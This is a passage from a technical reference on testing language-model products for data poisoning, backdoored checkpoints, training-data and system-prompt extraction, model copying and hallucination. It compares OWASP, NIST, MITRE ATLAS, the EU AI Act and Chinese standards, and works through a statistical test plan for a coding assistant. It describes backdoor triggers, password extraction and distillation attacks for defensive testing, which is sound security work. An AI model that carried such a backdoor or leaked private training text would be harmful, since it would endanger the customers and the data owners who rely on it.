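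### Where poisoning and extraction fit

The Astra card describes controls that bear on theft and tampering. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, restricts access to them, monitors for attempts to remove model weights from its systems, and runs a programme against insider threats. Its card for GPT-5.6 describes filtering training data for quality, harmful content and personal information.

These controls reduce some of the risks but do not measure them. Encryption protects a checkpoint if someone steals the file, but it does not stop a customer from training a student model on the model's answers. Although filtering out personal information leaves fewer phone numbers for the model to memorise, the developer still has to attempt extraction to find out how many it memorised. A filter for data quality can miss well-written poisoned text.

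Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* includes the results of an extraction test, so outsiders can see what Google measured. Google ran the usual 50-token test on a large sample of its training data and counted both exact copies and those within a 10% edit distance. The rates were lower than for earlier models, and near copies were much more common than exact ones. An automated detector found no personal information in the memorised output. These results do not show that stronger attacks would fail.

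Developers may leave such results out of a system card for several reasons, including secrecy. OpenAI describes part of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report that contains details useful to attackers, and a full account of how a company screens its data would help a poisoner avoid the screen. Developers may also expect publishers to quote a memorisation rate in court. There is also no generally accepted test for backdoors with unknown triggers.

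Different teams may also be responsible for this work. The distillation campaigns described earlier became public through reports on misuse after release, and the security department usually handles stolen weights. This division is sensible, but a customer who reads only the system card may miss relevant evidence. The customer can ask the developer when it last ran an extraction test, which checkpoint it tested, and whether the filters were on.

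A security team that reads only the sections on attacks can miss results on hallucination. Anthropic, for example, reports Sonnet 5's improvement on hallucination in its alignment assessment, alongside sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### How OWASP recast model theft and overreliance

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, publishes a similar volunteer-written list for applications built on language models. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has more than 30,000 members and released the list's latest edition this year. Loyola Marymount University's course notes reproduce the first list, and Elevate Consult's *OWASP LLM Top 10* matches its entries with those in the 2025 list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order.

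| Failure | First list | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Training data poisoning, 3rd | Data and model poisoning, 4th | Data and model poisoning, 5th |
| Copying a model | Model theft, 10th | Within unbounded consumption, 10th | Unbounded consumption, 6th |
| Recovering private training text | Sensitive information disclosure, 6th | Sensitive information disclosure, 2nd | Sensitive information disclosure, 2nd |
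| Recovering hidden instructions | No separate entry | System prompt leakage, 7th | Hidden context exposure, 8th |
| Hallucination | Overreliance, 9th | Misinformation, 9th | Misinformation, 7th |

"Overreliance" meant trusting a model's output without checking it. Testing for it would have to include people, because the failure lies partly in what they do with a false answer. "Misinformation" shifts the focus to the output itself, which a tester can grade without users. The change makes testing easier, but testers can miss a bad interface. If two products give the same wrong answers, the one that displays its sources may do less harm because users catch more of the errors.

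Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the 2026 definition of misinformation, which covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. Its causes include hallucination, ambiguous prompts and biased data. A benchmark of factual questions therefore tests only part of the category. An assistant that gives a true but incomplete account of a drug's side effects could do well on such a benchmark and still mislead a patient.

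OWASP's 2025 list no longer has a separate entry for model theft. It puts copying a model through an interface under unbounded consumption, next to attacks that overload a service or run up its bill, all of which can involve many queries. Two sources describe this change differently, and both are partly right. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes model theft as dropped, while Elevate Consult describes it as folded into unbounded consumption.

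Model theft and excessive use still need different tests. A developer can check a spending limit by sending requests until the system cuts the account off. That test would not have caught the July campaign against OpenAI, which spread its requests over thousands of users. The "unbounded consumption" category also doesn't fit a thief who takes the weights from a server without sending any queries. A team that maps its old "model theft" tests to this category should check that it still tests for distillation and the theft of stored weights.

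Infosecurity Magazine attributes the rise of unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth to the resources and costs involved in tackling the problem, so the rise does not show that OWASP became more worried about copying. The ranks also don't reliably show how often each failure happens. Prompt injection stayed first despite few known incidents, while OWASP counts misinformation among the top threats by number of incidents.

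According to Real Python, hidden context exposure, the new name for system prompt leakage, covers any context that is not meant for the user and that an attacker can read back. A tester should therefore try to recover retrieved documents and stored memories as well as the system prompt.

### How NIST and MITRE sort the same failures

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, introduced earlier, is one of two relevant NIST documents. It classifies deliberate attacks, so it leaves out ordinary hallucination. It separates poisoning from privacy attacks, which recover training data or copy the model.

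NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is organized around possible harms. It lists hallucination, which it calls "confabulation", as one of twelve risks. It puts data poisoning under information security, leaks of personal training data under data privacy, and excessive trust in a model under the relationship between people and AI systems. It suggests having testers attack a system with prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data) and model extraction. The profile is not binding and sets no failure rate for these attacks.

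MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The techniques include poisoning training data and extracting a model through its query interface. ATLAS covers hallucination only when an attacker can use it. Two of its techniques, discovering which names a model invents and publishing something under an invented name, together describe slopsquatting. A lawyer's AI assistant that invents a court case has no obvious place in the catalogue, although the mistake could be serious.

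The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) maps its risks to NIST, ATLAS and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. The mapping helps teams that use different vocabularies find each other's work. The categories are still not equivalent, so a team that has tested every ATLAS technique may have no test for ordinary factual errors.

### From a list of risks to a test

The OWASP Top 10 describes each risk and gives attack scenarios and mitigations. A company could read the entry on poisoning, review its data suppliers, and record the risk as addressed without running the model. That review may be useful, but it could not show whether the finished model has a backdoor.

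OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) has separate test cases for model extraction, hallucination and poisoned training sets. Each case describes an objective, a way to run the test and the expected result. Two teams that follow the guide will attempt similar tests, but they may reach opposite verdicts on the same system because each team has to choose how many attempts to make, who or what judges the outputs, and what failure rate to tolerate.

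OWASP published a separate top ten for AI agents in December 2025, covering risks such as goal hijacking and rogue agents. A coding agent with a poisoned checkpoint belongs on both the LLM list and the agent list, because the training data caused the fault and the agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is legally binding on companies. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, must ensure that it complies. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and marking exams. AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products, such as machinery,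 can also count as high-risk.

The Act does not treat a general chatbot as high-risk merely because someone could use it in these ways. A company that builds a general model into a tool for ranking job applicants and sells the tool is normally the provider and has to meet Article 15. The company will need information from the model's developer because it cannot inspect the pretraining data.

For cybersecurity, the article lists five kinds of problem that a provider's measures must address "where appropriate":

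- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- flaws in the model

The first two cover a hostile contractor and a backdoored checkpoint. On any natural reading, training-data extraction is a confidentiality attack. Copying a model's abilities is less clearly one, because the provider may have meant to give every answer the copier collects. Hallucination fits more naturally under accuracy, which the provider must declare, along with the relevant metrics, in the system's instructions for use.

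Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical requirements. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance by the provider. A company therefore can't choose its pass mark after seeing the results, but it can still choose a low one. Most providers of systems for the listed high-risk uses also assess their own compliance, with no outside auditor. European standards may eventually narrow the choice of tests.

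High-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force that July and postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Developers of the largest general models have separate duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply in August 2025. They must evaluate their models, document adversarial testing, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The testing must address "systemic" risks, those large enough to affect society widely. A developer could therefore satisfy that duty without measuring how often its model makes ordinary factual errors, such as misstating a company's refund policy.

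### China's numerical pass marks

China requires a security assessment for public generative AI services that can influence public opinion. The country's cybersecurity standards committee set out how to carry one out in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which became the basis of a national standard the following year. It has the numbers that the EU's articles lack:

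- Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen training items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- They put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

The third rule is meant to stop a model from passing by refusing everything. These marks mainly concern illegal or politically forbidden content, although the document also covers inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine.

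The first rule would be almost useless as a test for backdoors. Suppose that 250 of 10 million training documents carry a backdoor. A random sample of 4,000 would have about a 10% chance of including any of them, and the data could pass with as many as 160 unacceptable items in the sample. The rule is suited to problems that affect much of the data. None of the three rules tests whether a customer can copy the model.

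### Open testing tools

Loyola Marymount University's notes recommend Garak and PyRIT to students who want to test an application. NVIDIA maintains Garak, which sends a model prepared prompts and checks the replies with automatic detectors. Microsoft's PyRIT is more of a kit for building attacks, including long conversations in which one model attacks another. The table adds three other open tools and shows how each can help test for the failures in this reference.

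| Tool | Poisoning | Extraction | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | Can try a known trigger if the tester supplies it | Tests whether a model completes memorised texts | Tests for invented packages and acceptance of false claims |
| PyRIT | Same as Garak | Can automate attempts to recover private text or hidden instructions | Needs the tester's own questions and judge |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Attacks and defences, mostly for classifiers | Model-copying attacks, mostly for classifiers | Not designed for it |
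| LM Evaluation Harness | Can show a general loss of quality | Not designed for it | Runs standard factual benchmarks |
| ModelScan | Finds malicious code in model files, not backdoors in weights | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |

A clean report from one of these tools covers only the tests the user selected. Garak's check for memorised text uses well-known works such as popular novels, so a hospital would learn very little from it about whether a model fine-tuned on patient records will repeat them. The hospital would have to write new prompts from its own records or plant canaries before training. Garak's check for invented packages needs an up-to-date package list, as Churilov's corrections showed.

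Testing for distillation takes more work than running a scanner. None of the five tools can rule out an unknown backdoor in a large language model, so a downloaded checkpoint also needs the specialised tests described earlier.

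## A worked test plan for one assistant

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model from a public hub, fine-tunes it into a coding assistant, and sells access to it. The assistant can read a customer's files, run commands and install packages. Contractors wrote 5,000 of the 20,000 fine-tuning examples. The rest come from customers' support tickets, some of which contain passwords. All figures in this section, including the pass marks, are illustrative unless credited to a named source.

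The company starts by writing down who might cause each failure and what access they have.

| Failure | Who might cause it, and why | Their access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The checkpoint's uploader or a contractor, to run commands on customers' computers | The original weights, or a few hundred examples |
| Leaked training text | A customer looking for other customers' passwords | Text replies only |
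| Copying | A competitor that wants a cheap rival product | Text replies, through many paid accounts |
| Invented packages | An outsider who registers names that the assistant makes up | Text replies and a free registry account |
| Wrong answers | Nobody | None needed |

The testers have the model's weights, the training data and an isolated copy of the whole product. They settle the rest of the plan before the first run so that nobody can lower a pass mark after seeing a result.

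| Test (all figures illustrative) | Test cases | Judge | Metric and pass mark | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands | 3,000 different coding tasks with realistic file names | A program that reads the command log | Attempts to run code from an unexpected address: none | Block the release, find the source, and start again from a trusted checkpoint |
| Private text | All 400 passwords found in the tickets | Exact match | Chance of producing each password: at most one in a million per attempt | Block the release, delete the passwords from the data and retrain |
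| Package names | 2,000 coding tasks | A dated list of real packages | Answers with an invented name: at most 3% | Add a registry search |
| Package installs | 300 invented names, placed in a private registry | The installation log | Unapproved installs: none | Block the release and repair the control |
| Wrong answers | 1,000 programming questions | A second model, checked by people | Questions answered wrongly: below 5% with 95% confidence | Block the release, improve the model and use new questions |
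| Copying | A student model trained on 10,000 answers | Automatic checks on 5,000 coding tasks | Cost of copying half the benefit of fine-tuning: at least $5,000 | Change prices or usage limits |

### Why the command test needs 3,000 runs

If the assistant fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

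p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an assistant passes all n runs of a test, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. So 300 clean runs put the rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same "rule of three" for side effects that no trial patient had.

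Some software gives a slightly higher bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its upper limit after a clean result is about 3.7/n, or 0.12% for 3,000 runs. The plan should state which type of interval it uses.

A limit of zero failures also rejects some good models. If a model's true failure rate is 0.01%, a tenth of what the company allows, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. Allowing one failure in about 4,700 runs gives the same 0.1% bound and reduces the chance of rejecting this model to about 8%. The company could choose this design in advance, but can't switch to it after a failure. For hidden commands it keeps the limit at zero, because even one genuine payload would show that the model is poisoned.

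The runs must also be independent. If the testers ran 300 tasks ten times each, and each task always gave the same result, they would have only 300 independent observations and a bound of 1%. The bound also depends on how reliably the log reader catches forbidden commands. If it catches only half of them, 3,000 apparently clean runs give an upper bound of 0.2% on the true rate, not 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of a drug trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

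### A trigger that nobody tried

The 0.1% bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. A backdoor triggered by one company's directory name could work every time and still go undetected in 3,000 runs if no test task contains that name. If the trigger occurs in one real task in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 real tasks has a 26% chance of including it.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions for using test results to draw conclusions about actual use. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must resemble those in use, and success must extend beyond the inputs tested. The 3/n rule addresses only sample size.

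Kaur also suggests deciding whether more runs are worth the money by comparing how likely a clean result is under two possible failure rates. Three thousand clean runs are about 4.5 times as likely at a true rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so they are useful evidence for the lower rate. But they are only 1.16 times as likely at 0.005% as at 0.01%, so the same test does little to distinguish between two very low rates.

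A single run of a test can provide more evidence if good and bad models behave very differently on it. Suppose a backdoor scanner flags 90% of poisoned checkpoints and 10% of clean ones. A clean scan would then reduce the odds of poisoning by a factor of nine, but only for the kinds of backdoor on which those rates were measured. The company therefore spends part of its budget on a scanner instead of spending it all on more ordinary tasks.

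### Small risks over many attempts

In the package test, the assistant gives 40 answers with an invented name in 2,000 tasks, or 2%. This meets the 3% pass mark, but a customer who gives the assistant 32 independent tasks has a

1 − 0.98³² = 48%

chance of getting at least one invented name. The same calculation applies to an attacker who has a 2% chance per attempt and tries 32 times.

The attempts may not be independent, as *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out. If 2% of tasks always produce an invented name and the others never do, repeating one randomly chosen task 32 times gives only a 2% chance of finding an invented name. The testers therefore repeat some tasks to see whether failures come from particular tasks or from chance.

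To keep the risk over 32 independent tasks below 1%, the company would need a rate of about 0.03% per task, and it would need about 9,500 clean runs to demonstrate that rate. A model that invents package names in 2% of tasks far exceeds it. The company therefore relies on an installation control that allows only approved packages, and uses the rate of invented names as a measure of quality.

Testing the control takes fewer runs because it follows fixed rules and always treats identical requests the same way. For each of the 300 harmless packages in the private registry, the testers try installing it by direct command, from a requirements file and from inside a script. They test all three routes because missing one could leave a security gap.

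The judge that checks package names needs a current list of registered packages. Djire and colleagues used a registry snapshot from 4 March 2026 and built their tasks from descriptions of popular packages. The company adds tasks that need obscure packages, where the assistant is more likely to invent names. It also requires the assistant to complete at least 80% of the tasks, so that the assistant can't pass by recommending almost nothing.

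### A 4% error rate and its margin

In the test of programming questions, the judge marks 40 of 1,000 replies wrong. The assistant may reply "I don't know" to some questions, but it must answer at least 80% of them.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the margin at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96/1,000) = 1.2 percentage points.

The rate is therefore about 2.8% to 5.2%, if the judge is perfect and the questions are independent. If groups of questions concern the same document, the margin can be much larger. Miller found that allowing for such groups roughly tripled the margin on one reading test, which would raise the margin here from 1.2 points to 3.7.

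The formula is also unreliable when errors are rare. If a model gets none of 50 questions wrong, the margin is zero, which wrongly implies that the tester knows the true rate exactly. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend other methods, including the Wilson interval, which still gives a range when there are no errors. For 40 errors in 1,000 questions, the Wilson interval is 3.0% to 5.4%, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

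The 1.2-point margin applies to performance on similar unseen questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the institute's 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes this from performance on the fixed set of test questions, which has a smaller margin. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that standard intervals such as these leave out variation from prompt wording, the model's randomness setting and the choice of judge. Adding more questions does not remove that variation, so the company also runs part of the test with different wordings and a second judge.

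### When the judge makes mistakes

To check the judge, people label 100 wrong replies and 200 right ones. Some replies come from older models because the new one makes too few mistakes. The judge catches 90 of the wrong replies and wrongly flags two of the right ones. The earlier correction for judge errors changes the reported 4% to (4% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) = 3.4%.

That is below the 5% pass mark, but the estimate has a margin of its own. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, calculate how many replies the judge may flag before the model fails. Let m be the pass mark and, as before, d the judge's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. A model exactly at the pass mark would have an expected flagged share of

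t = f + (d − f) × m = 1% + 89% × 5% = 5.45%.

To limit the chance of passing a bad model to 5%, the tester lowers t by

1.645 × √[t(1 − t)/n + m²d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − m)²f(1 − f)/n₀],

where n is the number of test questions, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and right replies that people labelled. The first term under the root covers the choice of test questions, and the other two cover errors in the estimates of d and f. With n = 1,000, n₁ = 100 and n₀ = 200, the reduction is 1.6 points and the limit is 3.8%. The judge flagged 4.0%, so the model narrowly fails.

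The model may well be good enough, but the company hasn't shown that with the confidence it required. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from f, which is estimated from only two false alarms. If the company had labelled 1,000 right replies and found the same false alarm rate, the limit would have been 4.1%, and the model would have passed. The company can label more replies for its next test, but it can't keep adding labels to this one until the model passes.

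More test questions would not have removed this uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an unlimited supply of test questions and a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points still takes about 200 human labels. Another approach is to let the judge abstain. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches the web and passes the case to a person if it is still unsure. At a chosen confidence level, the method caps the error rate among the verdicts the judge does give.

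### Testing every password

The company has a list of the 400 passwords in the tickets, so it can test all of them rather than a sample. The testers would need about three million runs without a given password appearing to show by sampling that the model produces it less than once in a million attempts. With the model's weights, they can instead calculate that probability by multiplying the probabilities of the password's tokens, as researchers have done with passages from books.

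The result depends on the text before the password, so the testers use the original ticket, a shortened version and a direct request. They also repeat the calculation at every temperature (the setting that controls randomness) that customers can choose, because temperature can change the result too. Nazeri and colleagues sampled replies to one fixed prompt and saw no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0.

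If every password passes, an attacker who tries one of the tested openings 1,000 times has at most about a 0.1% chance of getting the password that follows it. A different opening could work better. If a password fails, the company also tells the customer to change it, since retraining doesn't help if someone has already copied the old one.

The system prompt needs a simpler check. The company assumes customers will eventually recover it, so it checks that the prompt contains no passwords or access rules.

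### What a copy would gain

A competitor can download the same original model, so the company only needs to protect what its fine-tuning added. The original model solves 50% of the coding tasks and the finished assistant solves 62%. The testers spend $200 to collect 10,000 of the assistant's answers, then train a copy of the original model on them. The copy solves 58% of the tasks, so it has gained 8 of the 12 percentage points that fine-tuning added.

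With only 500 tasks, the 8-point gain would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the copy might have gained almost nothing or the full 12. With 5,000 tasks, the margin is about 2 points. Copying well over $5,000 worth of work would cost only $200, so the assistant misses its pass mark. The result does not block the release, because any useful answers can help to train a copy, but it does mean that the company cannot rely on query prices for protection.

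### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

The company also plans to check its traffic for attempts to copy the model. It has 100,000 accounts, and one in 10,000 belongs to someone copying it. Its detector catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts.

| Accounts (illustrative) | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | 10 | 9 |
| Honest | 99,990 | about 100 |
| All | 100,000 | about 109 |

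Only 9 of the 109 flagged accounts, or about 8%, are copying the model. An automatic ban would block about 11 honest customers for every copier. A person should therefore review each flagged account, and the company should at most limit its number of queries temporarily in the meantime. The company can reserve bans for accounts with further evidence against them, such as shared payment details or thousands of coordinated prompts.

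The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for 90% of flagged accounts to be guilty. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 honest accounts without a false alarm, three times as many accounts as the company has. A second check can help, but only if it makes different mistakes. Both checks may flag an honest customer who runs automated jobs all night.

False alarms also build up over time. If the detector checks every account weekly, and each check of an honest account has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will flag about 5% of honest accounts within a year.

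Published false-alarm rates may not apply to individual accounts. The traffic detector from Liu and colleagues wrongly flagged 0.3% of legitimate batches, but each batch contained 1,500 queries. A small customer might take months to send that many, while a large one might fill several batches a day, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

### What blocks the release, and what to rerun

A test can block the release if a bad result would make the company unwilling to sell the assistant. The other tests inform the company's decisions about prices, limits and monitoring. The last three columns show which changes require rerunning a test.

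| Test | Role | New model | New training data | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands | Blocks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor scan | Informs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private text | Blocks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Package names | Informs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Package installs | Blocks | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong answers | Blocks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying | Informs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Account detector | Informs | No | No | Yes |

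The installation control works outside the model, so retraining the model doesn't affect it. A new tool might affect it by opening another route for installing packages. New tools also change what honest customers ask for, which can make the account detector less accurate. Some tests go out of date even if the company changes nothing. The package list needs regular updates, and the detector needs a new threshold if a different kind of customer starts to use the assistant.

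A model can also change while keeping the same name. Providers may serve the same model with different settings or in a compressed form that performs worse, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, UK and EU. The guidance recommends recording the model version, provider and settings with every result. It doesn't cover adversarial testing, but the same records would help there too.

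When the company compares an old version with a new one, it should give both the same questions. Suppose the old version gets 40 of 1,000 wrong and the new one gets 50 wrong. If the results are treated as separate samples, the one-point difference has a margin of error of 1.8 points and could easily be chance. But if both versions missed the same 35 questions, the old version alone missed 5 and the new one alone missed 15. Miller's method for paired results then gives a margin of 0.9 points, so the new version is probably worse. Testing the old version twice is a useful check, because two tests of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models (*evalci*, 2026).

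One successful retry is weak evidence of a repair. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single reply from a small Llama model agreed with the majority of 20 replies to the same prompt only 92.5% of the time. If a task fails one time in five, it will pass a single retry 80% of the time without any repair. The chance that it passes every retry falls below 5% only after 14 retries.

The company keeps its 1,000 test questions away from the developers, who have 3,000 others to work with. The network's guidance recommends a similar split, because developers who see the final questions may tune the model to them. The company also may not repeat a failed test to get a better result. A model that issues a forbidden command in 0.1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-run test, but the chance rises to 40% if the company runs the test ten times and counts only the best result.
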